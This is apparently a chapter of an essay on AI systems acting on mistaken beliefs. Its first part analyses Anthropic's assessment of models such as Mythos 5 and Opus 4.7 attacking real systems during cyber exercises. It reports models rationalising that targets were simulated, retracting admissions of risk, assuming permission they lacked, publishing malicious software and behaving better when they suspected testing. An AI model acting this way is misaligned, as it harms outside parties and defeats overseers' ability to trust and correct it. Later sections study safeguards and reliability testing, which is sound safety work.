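Anthropic also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in nearly nine in ten answers. By action 250 of 1,881, it did so in only about 15%. The share fell almost to zero after the software around the model summarised its context, and was still near zero when the model published its package. After a second summary, the share rose to about 40%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these changes must have come from what was in the context.

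Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note (27% of the time) than in the ordinary case (13%). When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that its surroundings were simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, although it had received no new evidence.

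A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes too. The researchers edited the text leading up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then ran the model repeatedly from there. It said that its target might be real in about 11% of runs with the unedited text, and in 88% of runs with added signs that the situation was real. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whether the researchers had added signs that the situation was real, signs that it was a simulation, or nothing. The added evidence changed the model's stated belief, but that belief was not guiding its behaviour.

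However, a model could say "might be real" while still thinking a simulation more likely. So the researchers added one line stating outright that the target was on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of the repeats it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Mythos 5 may have kept going partly because it had already started. When the researchers inserted a reminder into its records to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of repeats if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Its earlier steps seem to have outweighed the instruction, much as a record full of wrong totals made models more likely to write another one. The edited records still contained the model's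 earlier steps outside the exercise, so they can't show how it would have behaved without them.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company's system rather than a simulation. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It had inferred this from the company's name and from being able to reach the company's website from the exercise, and it almost never questioned the inference. In repeats of key moments, it mentioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of its reasoning passages.

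When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. It could therefore reach the right conclusion from information it already had, but only when asked.

The researchers then changed the evidence about each belief separately. When they added a business record showing that the company had existed for years, the model acted against the company's system in about 67% of repeats, compared with 69% before. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading rather than altering anything or trying to get past a login. A firm note from the people running the exercise cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 was therefore relying on its mistaken belief about permission, which a test of only whether it knew the company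 was real would have missed.

The model's stated probabilities should also have stopped it. When asked what the system was, it gave on average a 47% chance that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers, a 27% chance that someone had built the system for the exercise, and a 25% chance that it belonged to an unrelated company. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company is far above any sensible threshold. The July report described the model as believing that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, but the model's stated probabilities were less certain than that.

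### A research model that tested its surroundings

The research model wrote about 50,000 fragments of text while checking whether its surroundings were real. It found genuine security certificates, but also oddities, such as replies that seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed the internet. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 66% of it to be a sign of a real system, compared with 31% for the original model. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

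The model later noticed the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a cautiously hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of repeats. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. The assessment does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

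What this model wrote about its situation affected its behaviour. It stopped in every repeat when the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. When they let the model write its own reasoning, they asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those cases it then carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

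The researchers also changed the instructions to let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, and it always did so within a few turns of finding that its practice target was gone. The original exercise had no such option, which may have made the model more inclined to reach the convenient conclusion that its targets were simulated.

### False belief, biased reasoning or indifference?

An honest false belief could reasonably explain some of this behaviour. The prompts were wrong, realistic detail is normal in such exercises, and both Mythos 5 and the research model changed their behaviour when given an unambiguous statement. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 admitted more when it thought nobody would read the answer, or why it lowered its estimate when someone pointed out what the estimate implied.

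Biased reasoning explains those results better. It doesn't require the model to know that it is deceiving anyone, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The company looked for hidden doubt with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, the translation suggested that they were real. But the translations can include invented details. Some also described answers as building a justification for continuing, which may only be a fair summary of answers that argued for continuing. Anthropic treats these findings as weak support, which seems right.

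The explanation most damaging to Mythos 5 is that it cared little whether its target was real. It never tested its surroundings systematically, and five times it noted that its next step would work whether they were real or simulated, though none of those steps was harmful. It can't have been completely indifferent, because a model that gave no weight to harming strangers would have continued even after being told outright that the target was real. But a model could give that harm a small weight. If it gains 1 from continuing against a simulated target and loses only 0.1 from harming a real stranger, it will continue whenever it thinks the chance of a simulation is above about 9% (0.1/1.1). It would carry on through any number of hints and stop when told outright, which is close to what Mythos 5 did.

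The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 combined biased reasoning with too little regard for harm. The research model's behaviour looks more like biased reasoning alone, since its actions closely followed its conclusions. Opus 4.7 accepted a fact that Mythos 5 denied, but failed by assuming a permission that nobody had given. These differences matter because better evidence would correct an honest mistake but would do much less for a model that explains evidence away or needs very little confidence to act.

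### What newer models do

Anthropic built simulated scenarios to see whether other models behave the same way. Twelve scenarios tested for biased reasoning, which another model scored from 1 (none) to 10. A separate scenario recreated an impossible exercise, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

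| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% |

The two newest models in the table reasoned with much less bias than Mythos 5 and did far less harm. But Mythos 5 did the most harm without having the worst bias score, and Opus 4.7 did less harm than Mythos 5.1 despite a much worse bias score. Biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain the differences in harm, which is another reason to suspect that Mythos 5 also gave harm too little weight.

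These rates should be read with caution. Another model played the people and systems in the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model also did the grading. More importantly, in every run with a severely harmful act, the tested model had correctly concluded that something in its surroundings was fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as a simulation might leave real systems alone. That isn't very reassuring, because in the incidents Mythos 5 and the research model couldn't reliably tell simulations from real systems.

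Replaying the original records with newer models gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to its plan, Opus 5 always held back on its next turn and Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Each replay covered only one turn and began from another model's actions, so neither result shows what Opus 5 would do from the start of an exercise.

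Anthropic didn't find a single cause of the bias. One possibility is that models practise mainly in simulated settings during training, where "this is a simulation" is a good guess, and then carry that dangerous habit into other settings. Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the bias. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks designed to teach the model limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake.

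Nearly all this evidence comes from the company that built the models and concerns seven runs by four models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Readers could easily mistake two METR publications from autumn 2026 for the results of this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal Anthropic report from August. METR's report of 5 November is about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

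The UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident with Mythos 5, which provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so these runs didn't depend on the configuration mistake behind the other incidents. But there was the same uncertainty about what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

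Later models have continued to improve on such tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside its permitted area. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

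The belief "this is only a test" can therefore make a model behave worse or better. Mythos 5 used it as an excuse to do harm, and a later model may treat it as a reason to behave well while people are watching. To find out how an assistant treats a photographer's only copy of her pictures, a developer needs evidence from occasions when the assistant believed the pictures were real and could really be lost.

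## How should a system act when its beliefs may be wrong?

Even if the photographer's assistant states its confidence honestly and acts on it, it needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision. Suppose it is 90% sure that a folder of edited portraits has a copy. Deleting the folder gains 1 if there is a copy. If there isn't, the photographer can edit the portraits again from the originals, but that takes weeks, so the loss is 20.

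### Three rules

The action threshold comes from the rule of maximising expected value. At 90% confidence, deleting the folder has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1. The threshold is 20/21, about 95%, so the assistant should leave the folder alone. The main objection is that this result depends on the probability being accurate. If the assistant were wrongly 99% confident, it would calculate a gain of 0.79 and delete the folder. Defenders reply that the belief is then at fault, and that any rule gives bad results from bad inputs. This is true, but a designer who expects bad inputs may want a rule that is less sensitive to them.

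One option is for the assistant to guard against the worst plausible case. It uses a range of probabilities, say 85% to 99%, and judges each action by whichever figure makes it look worst. Deleting is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 20, or −2.15. The rule suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody has good grounds for any particular probability. But almost every action could end in disaster, and so could doing nothing, so an assistant that considered every possibility would have no acceptable option. The usual reply is that only plausible cases count, but someone has to decide which cases are plausible, and that judgement can be wrong too. Mythos 5, for example, could have judged it implausible that its target was real.

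In *Knowledge and Action*, the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. They oppose the standard picture, on which only degrees of belief matter and a person can act rationally on something without knowing it. Their view fits the way people criticise each other. If the assistant deleted the portraits on a hunch that there was a copy, the photographer could complain that it didn't know there was one. Hawthorne and Stanley also discuss a doctor who is confident that a needle is safe but doesn't know it. If he uses the needle, he breaks the norm but may have an excuse, unless he knew that he didn't know it was safe.

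Wolfgang Schwarz objects that we often have to act without knowing which option is best. All we can reasonably do then is choose one with a good chance of success and fairly minor drawbacks. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that what we need to know may be a probability. The assistant doesn't know that the portraits have a copy, but it may know that 90% of such folders do, and use that as its reason. The rule then gives the same answer about the folder as expected value does, but it also requires the assistant to know the 90% figure, perhaps from a record of past cases, and not merely generate it.

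Some supporters of the norm also hold that the stakes affect whether a true belief counts as knowledge, though *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown, 2008) argues against this view. If the stakes do matter in this way, the same evidence could let the assistant know about the copy when it is about to move the folder but not when it is about to delete it. The action threshold gives a similar result more simply, by changing the required probability.

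*Knowledge in Action* argues that the knowledge-based and probability-based accounts conflict less than critics have claimed. An agent probably needs something from both. It can't weigh every possibility, so before it calculates anything it has to take some things as settled, such as which drive is the backup drive. Hawthorne and Stanley's rule seems most useful for deciding which things the agent may take as settled.

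### What a check is worth

The assistant can usually check for a copy before it decides. Suppose the check is always accurate and takes time and effort worth 0.1. In 90% of cases, the assistant finds a copy and gains 1 by deleting the folder. In the other 10%, it finds none and leaves the folder alone. Checking first is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, compared with −1.1 for deleting at once and 0 for doing nothing.

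If the probability of a copy is *p*, checking first is worth *p* − 0.1 and deleting at once is worth *p* − 20(1 − *p*). Checking is better when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.1, which means *p* is below 99.5%. An overconfident assistant that puts *p* at 99.9% will skip the check. A fixed rule to check before every deletion protects against this, and even if *p* really is 99.9%, the unnecessary check reduces the expected value by only 0.08.

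Real checks are sometimes wrong. The table compares four checks, each with a penalty of 0.1 for using it, assuming the assistant deletes the folder whenever the check reports a copy.

| Check | Reports a copy when there is one | Reports a copy when there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Opening a few files | 90% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Looking for a folder with the right name | 100% | 50% | −0.2 |
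| Rereading its own note | 100% | 100% | −1.2 |

If the assistant finds a folder with the right name, its confidence should rise from 90% to 94.7%, which is still below the threshold for deleting the portraits. It should keep them whatever it finds, so this check isn't worth making. If it treats any positive result as permission to delete, it does worse than if it had done nothing. Rereading the note is also worse than not checking, since it carries a penalty of 0.1 and can't change the decision. A check that never misses a real copy is worth making here only if it wrongly reports a copy less than 40% of the time when there is none.

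### Making an action depend less on one belief

Designers can also reduce the damage a false belief does. If the assistant moves the portraits to a bin that empties after 30 days, the photographer's loss from a mistake might be 1, for the trouble of restoring them, instead of 20. The move is then worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, as much as a perfect check. The drawback is that her disk stays full for a month, and she has to notice the mistake before the bin empties. The assistant can also be wrong about whether a step is reversible. Mythos 5 couldn't take back its malicious software once outside systems had installed it.

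Control engineers have a stricter version of this idea, called the black-box simplex architecture, which Nora Ammann describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe runs a machine, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. At each step, software predicts whether the trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety if the advanced one ran it for two more steps. If not, the trusted controller takes over. The software only has to predict a short stretch of the future, but the machine performs worse while the trusted controller is in charge because that controller is more cautious.

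Asking a person is another kind of check, with its own error rates. If the assistant asks the photographer about 200 folders and each answer takes her 20 seconds, she spends more than an hour answering. If she starts approving requests without looking, her answers become as useless as the assistant's rereading of its own note. The assistant should therefore ask rarely and tell her what it hasn't verified. An assistant can also lose the instruction to ask, as Summer Yue found when her agent began deleting emails.

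Her agent couldn't have deleted her email if its account had lacked permission to delete. Permissions set outside the model don't depend on the model remembering or accepting them. By contrast, a notice that access was not permitted reduced Opus 4.7's actions against a real company's system but didn't end them. Restrictions do make a system somewhat less useful. A system using CaMeL, the design that blocks actions based on untrusted data, completed slightly fewer test tasks than an undefended one. An assistant that can't delete anything can't free space on the photographer's disk, so she has to delete the files herself.

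Sometimes the right action is to stop. There may be no way to free enough space without deleting the only copy of a file, and an assistant that has learned always to finish will be under pressure to conclude that another copy exists. An option to stop without penalty can help, as it did with Anthropic's research model. The option has to work, though, and the quit command in the Opus 4.6 run did not. Agents may also learn to give up too easily, a concern that partly explains why Anthropic left some impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. If 5% of tasks are impossible and an agent also abandons 10% of the others, it completes 85.5% of its tasks instead of 95%.

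### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate forming beliefs from pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his proposed Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how Scientist AI would work and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

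Developers would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as observed facts. A web page about "Sync" would become a record that the page claimed, on a certain date, that "Sync" only copies files. The truth of that claim would be a separate, unobserved statement, and the system would estimate its probability by working out what best explains all the records. If 10,000 pages make similar claims, the best explanation might be that they all copied one outdated manual.

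A predictor would then learn to estimate the probability of any statement, given these data and some starting assumptions. It could answer directly or use a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the predictor to assess. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It could score better only by explaining a fixed set of data, unlike a model trained on people's approval, which can improve its score by telling the photographer what she wants to hear.

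Ordinary program code would handle any actions, and a guardrail would check each output before releasing it. The predictor would estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the output, and the guardrail would compare the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of the two probabilities. If the probability of harm is 2% with the output and 1% without it, the log-odds differ by about 0.70. If the limit is 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the output.

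Such a guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm on exactly the questions that matter. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many such errors, all fitting together, or very large ones. They prove that, under certain conditions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

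These figures are invented, and how reassuring the theorem is depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a predictor is unlikely to make many coordinated errors by accident, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. But a single misunderstanding can produce coordinated errors. A predictor that took "synced" to mean "copied" would underestimate the risk in every question about synced folders, even if it had no goal. If misunderstandings like this are common, *R* or *C* may be much larger than the argument suggests.

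In mid-2026 Scientist AI was still mainly a design. The paper states what the rewriting of data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, the non-profit organisation behind the project, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It proposes experiments to test them. In July, LawZero announced a donation from NVIDIA of computing resources it needed to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

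Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor's beliefs about the world may also be wrong. They define safety relative to what the data and starting assumptions support, and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. They argue that an honest predictor can be wrong but won't mislead people in order to reach a goal, and that the software around it can leave a margin for error and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. This protects against deception better than it protects against ignorance. If the photographer's backup program stopped silently and nothing in the predictor's evidence reflects this, an honest predictor will still predict that the deletion is safe.

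### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's behaviour mathematically, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing to meet it.

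For the photographer, the world model might describe her drives, what each command does to them and how often drives fail. The specification might require at least a 99.9% chance that every picture still has a readable copy tomorrow. The assistant could propose any plan, but the software would carry out only plans that the verifier had shown to meet that requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how trustworthy they are, from level 0 (no model) to level 5. A level 1 model is a trained simulator that people can't inspect. A level 3 model represents causes and effects, and human experts have fully audited it. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it simplifies the laws of physics without misrepresenting them. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

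The obvious objection is that the proof applies to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of 0.1%, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand, so even a good model can't support a strong guarantee over many steps. Second, they argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a guarantee must cover everything the system might do. Third, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Theirs makes those assumptions explicit,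 so people can examine them, though they may still be false.

Ammann adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She applies this to synthetic DNA. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. She accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

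Critics doubt that such models will cover the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but not the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this conservative kind are feasible. He supports monitoring systems while they run, as Ammann recommends, but says monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. His criticism shows that "guaranteed" is a misleading name, but it is too strong if the guarantee is conditional, because a monitor can detect when the conditions have stopped holding.

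The practical results so far are mostly in software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs took a great deal of human work, and she hopes AI can now do much of it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the British government agency's £59 million programme, which originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth funding. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. By May 2026 it was concentrating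 on cybersecurity, and Ammann, who now directs the programme, judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only under such guarantees.

Software is a sensible place to start because people write its rules. Ammann points out that even there, once machines produce and check the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. For the physical world, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research area but notes that sound simplifications of physical laws are still hard to construct.

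### Limits that don't depend on the system's beliefs

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that safety shouldn't depend on what happens inside the AI system. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he proposes a "gatekeeper" between the system and the world. The system can reason in any way, but the gatekeeper blocks its solution unless the system supplies a valid proof that the solution meets the specification. For a machine that makes DNA, Omohundro suggests a simpler limit, in which a biosafety board approves a list of safe sequences and the gatekeeper blocks all others.

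Limits like these can prevent harm that depends on an action people can block, such as deleting data, making a payment or connecting to another computer. A limit that holds works equally well whether the system is mistaken, biased in its reasoning, misled by a web page or indifferent to the harm. A read-only account would have protected PocketOS's database whatever the assistant believed.

Limits can't prevent harm from the actions they allow. An assistant with permission to delete only from the Downloads folder can still delete the only copy of a contract that the photographer saved there. Limits also depend on the beliefs of the people who set them. The biosafety board might approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and Anthropic ran its 2026 exercises while wrongly believing that the models had no internet access. A capable system might also find a flaw in the gatekeeper.

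Advice is especially hard to limit from outside, because the harm happens when someone acts on it. If the photographer's assistant can't delete anything but wrongly tells her that copies of her pictures exist, she may delete the pictures herself. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to make chatbots safe, since natural language is too open for anyone to specify formally what a safe answer is.

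## Can reliability be shown before a system is relied on?

The photographer's assistant still acts on its own beliefs within the outside limits. Before the photographer lets it delete anything, she would like evidence that those beliefs are reliable. Testers could run the assistant on computers where they know which folders have copies, and count how often it is wrong when it concludes that a folder has one.

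Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and find no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For small *f*, that chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* and ln 0.05 is about −3. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

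About 300 flawless trials are enough to show that the assistant meets the photographer's 99% threshold. If one mistake turns up, the testers need about 470 trials in all. To show that the assistant fails less than once in a million cases, they need three million flawless trials, and even a good assistant may make a mistake in that many. One that fails once in a million cases on average has only a 5% chance of completing them all flawlessly, and one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance.

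### Aircraft software and test drives

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that could kill people if it failed, such as aircraft controls. The usual limits on the chance of failure go as low as one in a billion over ten hours. A program that just met this standard would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

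Developers may not save time by using the fall in a program's failure rate as they fix faults to predict how reliable it will be after further repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

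Testing is much quicker for a program that receives few inputs and processes each one quickly. If a program gets one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. The photographer's assistant is closer to this case, because it might delete a few folders a day and testers could build thousands of artificial disks. But the testers would have to know the right answer for each disk, and the disks would have to resemble the photographer's.

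Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that science can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is a good reason to measure reliability where the required level is modest, as it is for the photographer, but it doesn't make a one-in-a-billion requirement testable.

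*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

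Measuring the death rate takes far longer, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than people requires about 11 billion miles, or five centuries with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't show that driverless cars were safe before their release.

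### Evidence from driverless taxis

A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven a comparable distance. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The company doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it has too few miles. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of what they required.

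Waymo's staff also published a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

Other organisations have checked these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of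 Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars, and nearly the same reductions when the comparison included only recent human-driven cars.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have hurt fewer people than human drivers would have in the same places. We can infer little from it about other companies, because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, such studies are possible only for operators that publish their mileage. Waymo also pools the miles driven by many versions of its software. If next month's update introduces a new fault, it won't show up in the earlier miles, and it may take a long time to show up in new ones if it is as rare as the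 fault behind the Cruise recall.

The evidence also came after Waymo had put its cars on the road. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by tests and simulations, that the risk is acceptable. In one set of simulations, Waymo's software replaced human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

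Tests before release are much better at exposing a bad system than at proving a good one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Rejecting a system this unsafe takes far fewer than 275 million miles of testing.

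When a system passes, developers usually deploy it on a small scale first and expand its use if nothing goes wrong, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes. If an assistant makes 1,000 deletions without an error, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, so it should wrongly delete no more than about three folders on average in the next 1,000. Expanding gradually limits the damage at each stage, but the first users take a risk that nobody has yet measured.

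### One answer, many success rates

IIHS found that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures could be right, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. But a passenger's estimate of how much safer her ride is would depend on which figure she used.

Philosophers call a similar difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. But the process behind any belief belongs to many types, with different success rates, and the theory doesn't specify which type counts.

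Suppose a man with kidney disease asks a language model, in Portuguese, how much of a painkiller he can take. Testers have already scored the model on 10,000 medical questions.

| Type of question | Number in the test | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical question | 10,000 | 92% |
| Dose of a drug | 1,000 | 96% |
| Dose for someone with kidney disease | 50 | 70% |
| The same, asked in Portuguese | 2 | 50% |
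| This exact question | 0 | unknown |

The man's question fits every row. If he needs a 90% chance that the answer is right, the first two rows suggest he can rely on it, but the third suggests he can't. The last row can't help him even in principle, at least if the model always gives the same answer. The success rate in that row would be 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false, so every true belief would count as reliable. Narrower rows also contain less evidence. The model's 35 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 81%, and two questions provide almost no evidence.

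Juan Comesaña proposed classifying a belief by the evidence on which the believer bases it. The man's only evidence is that the model gave this answer, so this proposal would group his case with all the others in which someone simply believes the model. That may suit a judgement about whether he is being reasonable, but it ignores the fact that his question involves his kidneys. James Beebe proposed dividing a type further as long as the division changes the success rate, which would separate the kidney questions from the rest. This is more useful to someone deciding whether to take a pill. Critics reply that one can nearly always find another division that changes the rate, until the type contains only the case being judged.

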